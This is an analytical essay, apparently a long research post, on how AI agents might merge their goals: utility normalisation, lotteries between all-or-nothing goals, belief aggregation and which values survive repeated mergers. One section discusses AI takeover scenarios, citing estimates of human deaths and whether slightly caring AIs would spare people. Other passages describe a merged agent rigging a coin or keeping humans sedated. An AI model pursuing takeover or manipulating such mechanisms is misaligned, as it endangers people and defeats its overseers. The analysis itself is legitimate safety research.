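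Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen living people. It expects the true optimum to be higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power. The condition about differences is hard to meet, because a small group that seized power would probably consist of colleagues with similar backgrounds. A thousand of them might hold far fewer distinct values than the model assumes. Forethought also assumes that the correct moral view is linear in resources. On a view with diminishing returns, a small share of the universe would already achieve much of what matters.

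### Choosing the common unit again at each merger

In the ten-merger example, utilities had an obvious common unit because every value had the same utility function of resources. Real parents might need a formula to put their utilities on a common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several such formulas, mainly as ways to weigh rival moral theories against one another. Range normalisation scores each utility function's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Variance normalisation rescales the functions so that their utilities are equally spread around their averages. The paper tentatively concludes that variance normalisation is the best way to give every theory or person an equal say.

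Reapplying such a formula at every merger leaves M with far more weight than it would have if weights equalled resource shares. If utility is linear and each option gives the whole pool to one value, the starting agent's best option is to spend everything on L, which it scores at 0.95, while a partner with a single value scores its best option at 1. Range normalisation makes these scores equal by multiplying the starting agent's utilities by 1/0.95. After an equal merger, L and the partner's value both have a multiplier of 0.5, and M has one nineteenth of that. The new agent's best option is worth 0.5, so the next merger begins by doubling all its utilities, which cancels the halving that follows. After ten mergers, eleven values have equal weights and M still has a nineteenth as much as each of them. Its weight is 1/210 of the total, compared with 1/20,480 when weights equal resource shares.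 Variance normalisation, treating all the options as equally likely, gives M about 1/317.

With range normalisation, M still gets no resources that are equally productive for every value, but it gets any resource that is more than 19 times as productive for it, rather than 10,240 times. Range normalisation is less favourable to the tenth partner, which brought half of everything but has the same weight as the first partner, which brought less than a thousandth. The tenth partner would probably insist on a separate clause reserving 512 units for its own value.

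Range normalisation also seems to invite extortion, because the worst possible outcome helps to set the scale. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes this weakness, though it finds that range normalisation has the best formal properties of the methods it considers. Suppose M's ordinary options run from 0 to 1, and a rival then makes possible an outcome so bad that its utility for M is −9. The range is now 10, so every ordinary gain for M counts a tenth as much as before. The formula also fails for logarithmic utility and −1/x, because receiving nothing has a utility of minus infinity, which makes the range infinite.

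*Statistical normalization methods* also shows that an agent that rescales its utilities separately for each decision may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The paper's remedy is to fix the scale once, using the agent's prior probabilities of facing each set of options. Parents who followed that advice would have to consider possible future partners before the first merger, when they know least about those partners.

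### Would an AI that cares very slightly about humans spare them anything?

The most developed argument about tiny weights is about whether a very slight concern for humans would be enough to keep people alive if AIs with other goals took control of the world.

Sparing humans would take only a small share of what such AIs could eventually control. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month. That delay would reduce their long-run resources by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth.

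Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that the low cost of sparing Earth some sunlight gives an AI no reason to do it. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would cost it about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. He could easily afford that, but that doesn't mean he will send it to anyone who asks. Humans also couldn't expect to buy the sunlight through trade, since an AI could probably produce more with it than they could.

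This argument is correct if the weight is zero, and Redwood Research agrees that AIs with no reason to keep humans alive would end up killing them. The disagreement is over how likely the weight is to be exactly zero, and what a weight slightly above zero would do. Redwood Research put the chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at about 85%. The motivation might come from the AI's own preferences, or from other civilisations willing to trade for human survival. Redwood Research allowed a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, which left a chance of about 70% that one would exist and prevent mass deaths from industrial expansion. People could still die in the takeover itself, and Redwood Research estimated that about half of all people would die overall.

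A small motivation could fail for several reasons. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a large loss. An AI racing others for resources might lose a large share of them by slowing down, even if the AIs' combined loss was tiny. Or an AI might never get around to acting on the motivation, as people and organisations often neglect easy things they care about only slightly.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly prefers a living Earth may prefer an extra galaxy much more. The post's author answered that the caring in question is a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. The commenter agreed that this describes some human behaviour, and a mind that works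 like a parliament of smaller agents, but thought it a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success.

The two sides disagree mainly about γ. Suppose an AI gives human survival a weight of one billionth and almost all the rest to a single other goal. With logarithmic utility, humans get about a billionth of the resources, which is roughly what they would need to survive. With square-root utility they get a billionth of a billionth, with −1/x about three parts in 100,000, and with linear utility nothing. Calling the AI's concern "slight" does not tell us which utility function it has, and there is little direct evidence about how a future AI's goals would respond to enormous wealth. The post's author later became less optimistic, estimating about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to use more than one ten-billionth of their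 resources to keep humans alive.

Another objection is that an AI might care slightly about the wrong thing. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that having some humanlike preferences is different from having all human values at a low weight. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone's destruction. Its other preferences could also distort its concern for humans. People who like nature might still want to remove the parasites, and an AI that liked humans might similarly want to alter the humans.

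This objection is weaker against a negotiated merger, because M's parent can check that its exact utility function goes into the sum, which isn't possible when training an AI. But even if M is copied exactly, the merged agent may not satisfy it in the way M's parent intended. If M's utility function scores a sedated human nearly as highly as a free one, and a larger value in the pool favours quiet, the merged agent will keep its humans sedated.

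## Two all-or-nothing goals settled by lottery

Most of the values discussed so far could gain something from a little more of the universe, but an all-or-nothing goal gains nothing until its share reaches a threshold. Less than two months after suggesting that AIs would do better to merge than to trade, Dai found that two agents with such goals may refuse to merge.

In Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, because that would take 120% of the universe, but both could fail if a war destroyed too much or if they divided the universe equally and each stopped at 50%. If the thresholds were 50% or lower, a merged agent could satisfy both goals.

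### Why the less likely goal gets nothing

Suppose an agent in control of everything would have a 99% chance of success if it aimed for paperclips and 98% if it aimed for staples. A merged agent that gives each goal a weight of one half scores the paperclip plan at 0.495 and the staple plan at 0.49, so it will always aim for paperclips.

If the staple AI knows this in advance, it will refuse to merge. Suppose a war would give each AI a 40% chance of success, with a 20% chance that both fail. The staple AI would prefer a 40% chance of success to none. Raising the weight on staples above about 0.5025 would make the merged agent always aim for staples, so the paperclip AI would refuse.

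A coin toss between the two plans would give the paperclip AI a 49.5% chance of success and the staple AI 49%, so both would prefer it to war. Dai says that the AI with the less likely goal should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance. That figure suits two equally strong AIs, but if war would give the paperclip AI a 48% chance and the staple AI 32%, both would do better with a 60–40 lottery, which would give them about 59% and 39%.

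The problem also depends on both AIs knowing which goal is easier. If they merge before finding out, and each goal is equally likely to be the easier one, the ordinary merged agent already gives each goal an even chance of being chosen, so the AIs don't need to toss a coin.

### Why expected utility cannot favour the coin toss

Expected utility is an average, so a lottery between two plans can't score higher than the better plan. With equal weights, the coin toss gives the merged agent an expected utility of 0.4925, which is less than the 0.495 it gets from aiming for paperclips. If the weights make the two plans equally good, the coin toss is as good as either.

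This follows from independence, one of the four consistency conditions behind expected utility. According to the online essay *On The Independence Axiom*, a preference between two gambles should depend only on where they differ. Suppose an agent is indifferent between the two plans, and a coin toss leads to paperclips on heads and staples on tails. Replacing staples with paperclips on tails shouldn't matter to this agent. The replacement makes paperclips certain, so the agent must be indifferent between the coin toss and certain paperclips.

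Harsanyi's theorem still holds here. On a graph of the two AIs' chances of success, the Pareto optimal lotteries lie on a straight line from (0.99, 0) to (0, 0.98). At weights of about 0.4975 for paperclips and 0.5025 for staples, the ruler from the cake example lies along this line, so every one of these lotteries maximises the weighted sum, but so does each plan without a lottery. The merged agent is therefore indifferent between tossing the coin and not tossing it, and neither parent has enough assurance that it will.

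Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the resulting AI is irrational, and that standard decision theory may not suit agents that represent groups. The example doesn't quite require this conclusion, because the two AIs can hold a lottery without building an agent that likes lotteries.

### Three ways to include a lottery

The parents can have the coin tossed before the merged agent exists by handing their assets to a neutral machine, which tosses it and builds an agent with the winning goal. That agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Both transfers must come before the toss, because an AI that lost but still had its fleet would fight for any chance of success above zero.

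The parents can also bind the merged agent to a policy by giving it a utility function that scores paperclips if the coin lands heads and staples if it lands tails. This is consistent with expected utility because the result of the toss is part of the outcome. However, the agent would slightly prefer heads, since paperclips are more likely to succeed, and it would rig the coin if it could. The parents therefore need a random event that the agent can't influence.

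Or they can build an agent that values fair chances. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, drop independence for the group but keep it for the members. They instead require that when the group is indifferent between two options and its members disagree about them, the group strictly prefers a fair coin toss to either. Together with some milder conditions, this implies that the group's goal is a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities, so it can include squares and products of those utilities as well as sums.

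The simplest example is the product of the two expected utilities. If both plans were certain to succeed and the agent aimed for paperclips with probability p, the product would be p(1 − p), which is 0 when the agent is certain to choose one of the plans and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at even odds. A stronger paperclip AI could ask for an extra term, such as 0.2p, which would move the maximum to p = 0.6.

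### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists were debating goals of this kind long before Dai's example. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to Harsanyi's theorem with the case of a government that has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. The equally weighted sum of their utilities is the same whether the government gives the good to the first citizen or tosses a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both citizens a chance. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) addresses the objection with a planner that chooses at random instead of following one fixed ranking.

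Epstein and Segal cite a real case in which a judge took a similar view. After a shipwreck in 1841, a sailor named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Baldwin, the judge at his trial, said the victims should have been chosen by lot.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others should follow higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs. The economist Amartya Sen answered that a higher standard need not include independence. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) agrees with Sen and points out that Harsanyi's conditions prevent a society from being more cautious about risk than its members are.

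Harsanyi also thought that artificial lotteries were superfluous, because the distribution of genes and life histories is already a lottery. Epstein and Segal accept that a natural lottery can be as good as an artificial one. This applies to the two AIs if they merge before they know which goal is easier. Once they know, the AI with the harder goal has already lost the natural lottery, and it won't agree to a merger that relies on it.

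The AIs want a lottery because each needs a better chance than war would give it, not because they care about fairness, which was Diamond's reason. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) doubts the value of a lottery for an indivisible item, since only one party can end up with it in any case. To test the intuition, it asks how much risk of destroying the item we should accept to hold a random draw. An impartial judge might say none. The two AIs would accept a risk of up to about 18%, at which point the staple AI's 49% chance falls to about the 40% it expects from war.

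### Why the agent should not toss again

Suppose the merged agent values fair chances and the coin lands heads. If it looks only at what can still happen, it faces the original choice again, between making paperclips for sure and tossing a coin, and it prefers to toss. It would keep tossing forever and never make anything. A rival could charge it a small fee for each new toss.

Machina (1989) answers this in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She tosses a coin, and the child who loses asks her to toss it again, arguing that she prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself. The mother can refuse because that child has already had a chance.

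Trautmann and Wakker (2010) explain in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* that someone who cares about fair chances must give up one of two natural principles. The first is consequentialism, which here means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The second is dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan one made at the start. Machina gives up consequentialism, so the risks each child took in the past still count.

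A calculation by Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* supports the mother. A second toss after the first winner is known would leave that winner with an overall chance of one quarter and the loser with three quarters. An agent whose goal is the product of the two chances would see its score fall from 1/4 to 3/16, so it keeps the first result if it judges the whole procedure.

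But even an agent that never tosses again might undo part of the deal. In an example from Epstein and Segal, two people toss a coin for a unit of health and plan to divide some money equally. After the toss, an equal split would give the winner a utility of 12 and the loser 2, for a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would make these 10 and 3, for a product of 30, so a planner that maximizes the product would break the agreement. Epstein and Segal propose updating the goal after the toss to give less weight to the loser, who would have won if the coin had landed the other way.

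A comment on *On The Independence Axiom* summarises the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's objection that an agent that sticks to its plan either acts against its present preferences or has changed them, and that changing them does not defend the original ones. This is a serious objection to a theory of how individuals should choose, but it matters less for a merger, because the parents only need an agent that will carry out the result of the coin toss. They can build one whose preferences change depending on how the coin lands, like the agent bound to a policy.

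But they should be careful about copying human ideas of fairness. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked people to distribute lottery tickets between two households, A and B. Household A already held ten red tickets, and most people gave all ten blue ones to B, so that each had a 50% chance. When they learned that the winning ticket was blue, most people wanted to divide the blue tickets equally, which would raise A's overall chance to 75%. About 40% of the subjects strictly preferred to commit in advance and about 30% preferred to stay flexible, but those who tended to switch were more likely to want flexibility. A merged agent with the same habit would give the loser of the first lottery a second chance, so the parents would no longer have the even odds they agreed to.

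### Ten lotteries in a row

The lottery solves the problem for one merger, but its effect changes when mergers are repeated. Suppose that in the earlier series of ten mergers with equally large partners, M is now an all-or-nothing goal and the only goal of the agent that starts with 1 unit. At each meeting, the two sides hold a lottery with odds proportional to their resources, and all their combined resources go to the winner's goal.

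| Lotteries held | Chance that M survives | Units M controls if it survives | Expected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

M's expected holding never changes, but after ten lotteries there is a 99.9% chance that M has disappeared. A value with a divisible goal and logarithmic utility would be certain to keep its original holding through the same series of mergers.

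M's agent still has good reason to accept each lottery, because the lotteries nearly triple its chance of survival compared with war. If it fought every rival instead, and each war had a 10% chance of ruining both sides, it would have only about a 1 in 2,900 chance of winning all ten wars.

This can happen even if the rivals don't double in size. When the odds are proportional to resources, M's chance of winning every lottery equals its starting share of all the resources that eventually enter. If M and its ten rivals each started with 1 unit, that chance would be 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × 10/11 = 1/11.

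The same rule applies to a gene variant that neither helps nor harms the animals that carry it. In a population of 512 animals with two copies of each gene, a new variant starts as one copy out of 1,024. Some animals leave more offspring than others by luck, so the variant's share rises and falls, but its expected share stays the same each generation. Eventually the variant either dies out or reaches fixation, meaning it replaces every other variant. The chance of fixation is 1/1,024, equal to the starting share.

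A gene variant that becomes rarer in one generation can recover later, but M is gone once it loses a lottery. Mutation also keeps adding new variants to a population, while lotteries between goals only remove goals, so variety can't recover unless new values come from somewhere else.

Suppose 1,024 agents each start with 1 unit and a different all-or-nothing goal, and pair off for ten rounds of even lotteries. After the first round 512 goals remain, after the second 256, and after the tenth only one. Every goal had the same chance of winning, and no agent accepted worse odds than its resources justified, so a process that is fair at every step can still end with all resources devoted to a single goal.

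## Partners who disagree about the facts

The paperclip AI and the staple AI agreed about how likely each plan was to succeed. In the same post, Dai described two AIs that disagree. They find an alien artefact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. A plaque says they may try to open it the next day, for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors (the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees new evidence).

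If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge into an agent that averages their priors, that agent gives each guess a probability of 0.45. A try is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, less than the 2 that the dollar would bring elsewhere, so the merged agent does not try to open the safe. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

### Why no average of the beliefs will do

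Averaging the probabilities differently would not help. Trying a combination is worth a dollar only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, and a single set of probabilities cannot give two combinations that high a chance each. The merged agent will therefore try at most one of the guesses, and an AI whose guess it doesn't try would rather have stayed separate.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied groups that form their beliefs only from the members' beliefs and their values only from the members' values. They proved that if such a group must also adopt any belief that all its members share, and must always choose a Pareto optimal option, it has to adopt one member's beliefs entirely. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion for agents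 whose choices reveal both their utilities and their probabilities. Apart from some special cases, only a dictatorial rule satisfies a weak version of the Pareto condition, and no rule satisfies a strong one.

Some rules remain possible if the group gives up part of the Pareto condition. Dietrich (2021) shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group can maximise expected utility and update its beliefs correctly if it adds its members' utilities and combines their probabilities by multiplication instead of addition. But this method still produces a single set of probabilities, so it would not persuade the two AIs at the safe.

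### Betting on the colour of a cake

The alternative is to keep each parent's beliefs attached to that parent's utility function. Critch worked out how an agent built this way has to behave, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) develops the result. Its main example is again the robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, whose utilities are 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none.

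This time they disagree about what colour the cake will be. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and 10% sure that it will be green, and Bob's probabilities are the other way round. Neither cares about the colour, but both like a plan in which the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this plan, compared with 20 from an even split.

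No fixed pair of weights can produce this plan. The colour can matter only if Alice's weight is exactly one third or two thirds. At any other weight, the robot either always gives the whole cake to the same person, which leaves the other with 0, or always cuts it in half, which gives both 20. At one third, the robot is indifferent between cutting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose between them based on the colour. But Alice would never get more than half a cake, so she could expect at most 20. The same is true of Bob when Alice's weight is two thirds. Every fixed pair of weights therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

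The bet is worthwhile only if the disagreement is fairly large. If each partner were only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and both would prefer to cut the cake.

### How the weights move

The theorem covers any series of observations and actions. It says that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w1 and w2, the agent always chooses the action with the highest value of

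w1 · P1(evidence) · E1[U1] + w2 · P2(evidence) · E2[U2]

P1(evidence) is the probability that the first parent's prior gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given the agent's actions. E1[U1] is the utility the first parent would expect from the action after updating its own beliefs on the same evidence. The second parent's terms are defined the same way.

The formula differs from an ordinary weighted sum in two ways. First, the agent uses each parent's own beliefs to judge what is good for that parent, and never forms a joint opinion. Second, it multiplies each parent's weight by the probability that parent assigned to the evidence, so the better predictor gains weight. If the parents have the same beliefs, the agent multiplies both weights by the same number, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

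In the cake example with equal starting weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice then has 90% of the total weight, which is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake.

The same rule solves the problem of the safe. The merged agent can spend one dollar on each AI's guess and devote the contents to the goal of whichever AI was right. Each AI expects 2.7 from this by its own beliefs, the same as if it had stayed separate, so neither has a reason to refuse.

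The formula can be derived by imagining that a coin toss, with probabilities w1 and w2, has already determined which parent is right about everything. If the first parent is right, the world works as that parent believes and that parent's goal is the correct one. An agent that doesn't know the result will update on the evidence in the usual way, and its probability that the first parent is right will change exactly as the first parent's weight does. The coin toss is imaginary, and nothing in the world connects good predictions with good goals. But Critch suggests that for a person whose mind worked like this, the shift in weight might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

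### A small experiment

Desai and colleagues built a simple agent of this kind and ran it in a grid world, a game in which an agent moves one square at a time towards a goal. The first parent wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of sending it to the wrong square because the ground was slippery.

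In the first test, the ground was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned and went to goal 1. The first parent had been certain that all eight moves would succeed, while the second had given this a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The first parent's weight relative to the second's had therefore grown about sixfold.

In the second test, the ground was slippery and the first move went wrong. The first parent had thought this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover. A parent that is certain of something false can lose all its weight after one observation.

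The researchers also estimated what the losing parent would have expected at each stage, by running 100 simulations from each position under that parent's beliefs. In the first test, the second parent remained hopeful until the agent turned, when its expectations fell sharply. A parent in this position might want to end the cooperation, as Desai and colleagues point out, but in a complete merger no separate parent remains to do so.

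The demonstration used a tiny world with two fixed beliefs, so it adds little evidence beyond the proof. One referee, whose report accompanies the paper by Desai and colleagues, also doubted that people would accept such an agent, because people often prefer a fair result to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else.

### Twenty cakes

The effect is much stronger when the evidence accumulates. Suppose the robot divides 20 cakes, one after another. Alice believes each cake has a 90% chance of being red, Bob believes each has a 90% chance of being green, and neither changes their mind. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and each green cake divides it by nine. If their weights start equal, and 12 cakes are red and 8 are green, the final ratio is 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

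Neither Alice nor Bob predicted well, since each expected 18 cakes of one colour and the actual numbers were close to even. Yet Bob now gets nothing from the next cake, whatever its colour, and he won't receive a whole cake again until green cakes have overtaken red ones. If each cake really has a 60% chance of being red, the chance that this ever happens is about 13%. If Alice and Bob had logarithmic utility, the robot would divide each cake in proportion to the weights, and Bob would get about 0.015% of it.

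Bob accepted this plan because he was more than 99.99% sure that he would be ahead after 20 cakes. So was Alice.

A parent that knows little but can learn loses weight much more slowly. Suppose Alice knows the chance of red is 60%, while Bob starts out thinking every frequency of red cakes is equally likely and learns from each cake. After 12 red cakes and 8 green ones, the weights are about 3.8 to 1 in Alice's favor. After 1,200 red and 800 green, they are about 36 to 1. By then Bob's predictions are almost as good as Alice's, but he never regains the weight he lost while learning.

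### Which traders survive in a market

Blume and Easley (2006) found the same pattern in markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, they studied economies in which consumers differ in their goals, beliefs and patience. They proved that in any Pareto optimal allocation, only beliefs and discount factors, which measure patience, determine whether a consumer survives in the long run or ends up with practically nothing. Consumers' goals make no difference, and if everyone is equally patient, only beliefs matter.

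The result carries over to mergers because a Pareto optimal allocation and a merged agent that follows the theorem both maximise a weighted sum of everybody's expected utility, with each person's expectations based on their own beliefs.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, set out the conditions for a simple version of this economy:

- The total amount of resources stays within fixed limits.
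- Returns diminish for every trader, and a little more becomes enormously valuable as a trader's consumption approaches zero.
- No trader gives a probability of zero to something that can happen.
- Markets are complete, which means that traders can bet on every possible event.

Relative entropy measures the error in a trader's beliefs. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between each observation's true probability and the probability the trader gave it. If 60% of cakes are red, Alice's error is about 0.31 and Bob's is about 0.75. Because of this difference of 0.44, a typical cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by about 1.55, and 20 typical cakes multiply it by 6,561.

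To gain weight, a trader only has to be less wrong than the others. Alice is badly mistaken, but she ends up with almost all the weight because Bob is even more wrong. If Carol, who believes that 60% of cakes are red, had joined them at the start with equal weight, she would have about 505 times Alice's weight after the 20 cakes.

If two traders are equally wrong, neither disappears for good, but they don't settle into equal shares either. If half the cakes are red, Alice and Bob would each spend long periods with nearly everything and long periods with nearly nothing.

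Copying the best predictor doesn't ensure survival. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, considers a trader who always adopts the beliefs of whichever rival has done best so far. If the lead keeps changing, this trader switches late each time, and the small losses add up until it vanishes. Massari shows that, when all traders have equal discount factors, a trader vanishes exactly when its beliefs are less accurate than a Bayesian mixture of all the traders' beliefs. Comparing traders in pairs may not reveal this, and Massari notes that one of Blume and Easley's earlier conditions wrongly implies that the copying trader would win.

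The condition on total resources may matter for repeated mergers, because a pool that doubles at each merger soon outgrows fixed limits. Massari reports that attitudes to risk can affect survival in a growing economy. If all the traders have the same utility function, from the family that includes the square root, the logarithm and −1/x, the result still holds for shares of the total. But a trader whose share shrinks towards zero could still hold a constant or growing amount if the total grows fast enough.

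#### When traders cannot bet on everything

The result can fail in incomplete markets, where some bets are unavailable. Blume and Easley mention a trader who is far too optimistic, so he saves too much and ends up dominating the market.

Pessimism can have the same effect. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) reports this result from a simulation with two kinds of trader. Total income was always 1, and in each period a fair coin decided which kind received two thirds of it and which received one third. One kind knew the coin was fair, while the other believed its own chance of getting the smaller income was 55%.

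When traders could bet on the coin, the mistaken trader's average consumption fell from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 periods. The trader blamed the losses on bad luck and still expected to end up with everything. When traders could only save and borrow through a simple bond, the mistaken trader saved heavily out of pessimism, and that trader's average consumption rose from 0.492 to 0.526. So a wrong belief can help its holder gain resources if it leads the holder to save and others cannot bet against it. A merged agent that follows the theorem is like the first case, because it settles every bet its parents would have wanted to make.

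### Whether this counts as value drift

Value drift usually means a change in an agent's goals that its earlier goals did not call for. By that definition the robot has not drifted, because its plan from the beginning was to favour whichever parent predicted better, and both parents chose that plan over every alternative. The weights changed a lot between the time before the first cake and the time after the twentieth, but the robot followed the same policy throughout.

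But the outcome for Bob's values is as bad as if the robot had drifted. His values lost influence because he was wrong about the colour of cakes. That mistake has nothing to do with how good his values are, how strongly he held them or how few resources the robot would have needed to satisfy them. After many mergers and a great deal of evidence, the surviving values would be those whose holders happened to start with the best priors.

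The selection may not be random, since some values come with beliefs about how the world works. In one of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they merge with these beliefs and the Horsemen don't appear, Alice's values lose most of their weight, including those unrelated to the Horsemen.

How much this matters for advanced AIs depends on whether they would still disagree after comparing everything they know. If their disagreements come only from different information, the effect should be temporary.

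### Three ways to limit the losses

The parents could share their evidence before they merge. If this brings Alice and Bob to the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and no value is lost through a bad prediction. But a parent may want something in return for its information, and Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower weight in exchange for what Bob knows. The parents might also misreport their beliefs to get better terms. And sharing evidence can't remove a disagreement that comes from different priors. The theorem is meant for this case, since it assumes that each parent already knows what the other believes and has chosen not to change its mind.

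They could also limit the size of the bets by having the robot treat each cake as a separate bet and reset the weights afterwards. Alice would then get the 12 red cakes and Bob the 8 green ones. By their own beliefs, each would expect about a tenth less than before, because they would get 27 from every cake instead of nearly 30 once the evidence had built up.

Blume and colleagues compared two such limits for markets. A tax on trades slows a mistaken trader's losses but doesn't stop them, while a borrowing limit caps how much anyone can lose. They looked for the worst outcome any trader could suffer across a range of true probabilities and mistaken beliefs. Compared with unrestricted betting, a borrowing limit of two years' average income improved this worst case by as much as a permanent 20% rise in consumption would. But traders also use the same markets to insure themselves, and a limit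 that is too tight prevents this. In their example, the best limit was 36% of a year's income, just above the 33% that traders with correct beliefs would borrow to even out their incomes. If everyone's beliefs are close to the truth, a restriction such as allowing only bonds does more harm than good.

Finally, the parents could guarantee each other a minimum. Suppose a quarter of the cakes always go to Alice, another quarter to Bob, and the bet covers only the remaining half. In the long run each expects about 22.5 per cake, down from nearly 30, but the loser still gets 7.5. The guarantee should be in cakes rather than weight, because the robot gives Bob nothing at any weight below one third, so a guaranteed weight of 0.1 would get Bob nothing.

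These last two remedies limit a bet that is Pareto optimal by the parents' own beliefs, so any such limit looks like a loss to at least one of them. In these examples it looks like a loss to both, because Alice and Bob each think the guaranteed minimum is almost entirely a gift to the other. They would accept it only if they had some doubt about their own priors that those priors did not already include, or if someone else required it.

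#### Should anyone respect an agreement based on contradictory beliefs?

There is a reasonable case for requiring it. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but they can't both be right. If each cake is a separate bet and 60% of the cakes are red, Alice gets an average of 18 and Bob gets 12, both less than the 20 each would have got from an even split. Blume and colleagues prove a general version of this for their markets. If two people with different beliefs both receive something, an allocation that is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs can't also be Pareto optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are.

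Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each scores winning as 1, losing as −5 and no duel as 0, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer the duel only because their beliefs contradict each other, so their agreement is not a good reason for society to prefer it too. They propose that society respect unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Under that weaker condition the impossibility no longer holds, and society's beliefs and utilities can both be weighted averages of its members'.

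This is persuasive as advice for a government, which doesn't need its citizens' consent for every decision, but it is less useful for a voluntary merger. The two AIs at the safe refused to become an agent with averaged beliefs, and telling them that they can't both be right wouldn't change their minds, since each already thinks the other is wrong.

### What a later partner is bargaining with

Suppose Carol wants to merge with the robot after the twentieth cake. The robot's goal is now almost entirely Alice's, but it would shift back towards Bob's after a run of green cakes. An agreement that gives Carol "half the weight" also has to specify her prior, because later evidence will change her weight as well.

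Critch notes that the theorem extends to any number of parties who join one after another, in any order. When Carol joins, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's stays at 6,561 to 1. After that, with every new cake, each person's weight is multiplied by the probability that person gave to its colour.

A pool with varied beliefs is well protected against losing weight to newcomers. If Alice and Bob enter a new merger with equal weights, the pool always keeps at least half the weight it would have had by relying only on whichever of them turned out to predict better. Alice's predictions protect the pool when red cakes are common, and Bob's do when green cakes are common. However, the parent who predicts badly still loses weight within the pool.

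Carol also has to forecast how the weights will move, using her own beliefs. If she thinks that 60% of cakes are red, she expects Bob's values to keep losing weight. If she shares some of those values, the merger is worth less to her than it would be if the weights stayed as they are. If she dislikes them, she may prefer to wait, because each additional red cake makes the robot nine times more willing to trade Bob's values away.

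She could ask the robot to freeze its weights before the merger, so that she knows what she is joining. Bob still expects a long run of green cakes, so he estimates that he would lose nearly 30 per cake under a freeze. But the robot gives Bob's losses only 1/6,561 of the weight it gives Alice's, so it would accept the freeze if Alice gained even slightly less than 0.005 per cake.

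## A patient and an impatient partner

Even if two parents agree about every fact, one can lose influence over the merged agent because they may differ in patience. Suppose the paperclip AI has a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that it multiplies a benefit's value by 0.99 for each period it must wait, and the thumbtack AI has a discount factor of 0.98. A benefit 100 periods away is then worth 37% of its full value to the paperclip AI and 13% to the thumbtack AI.

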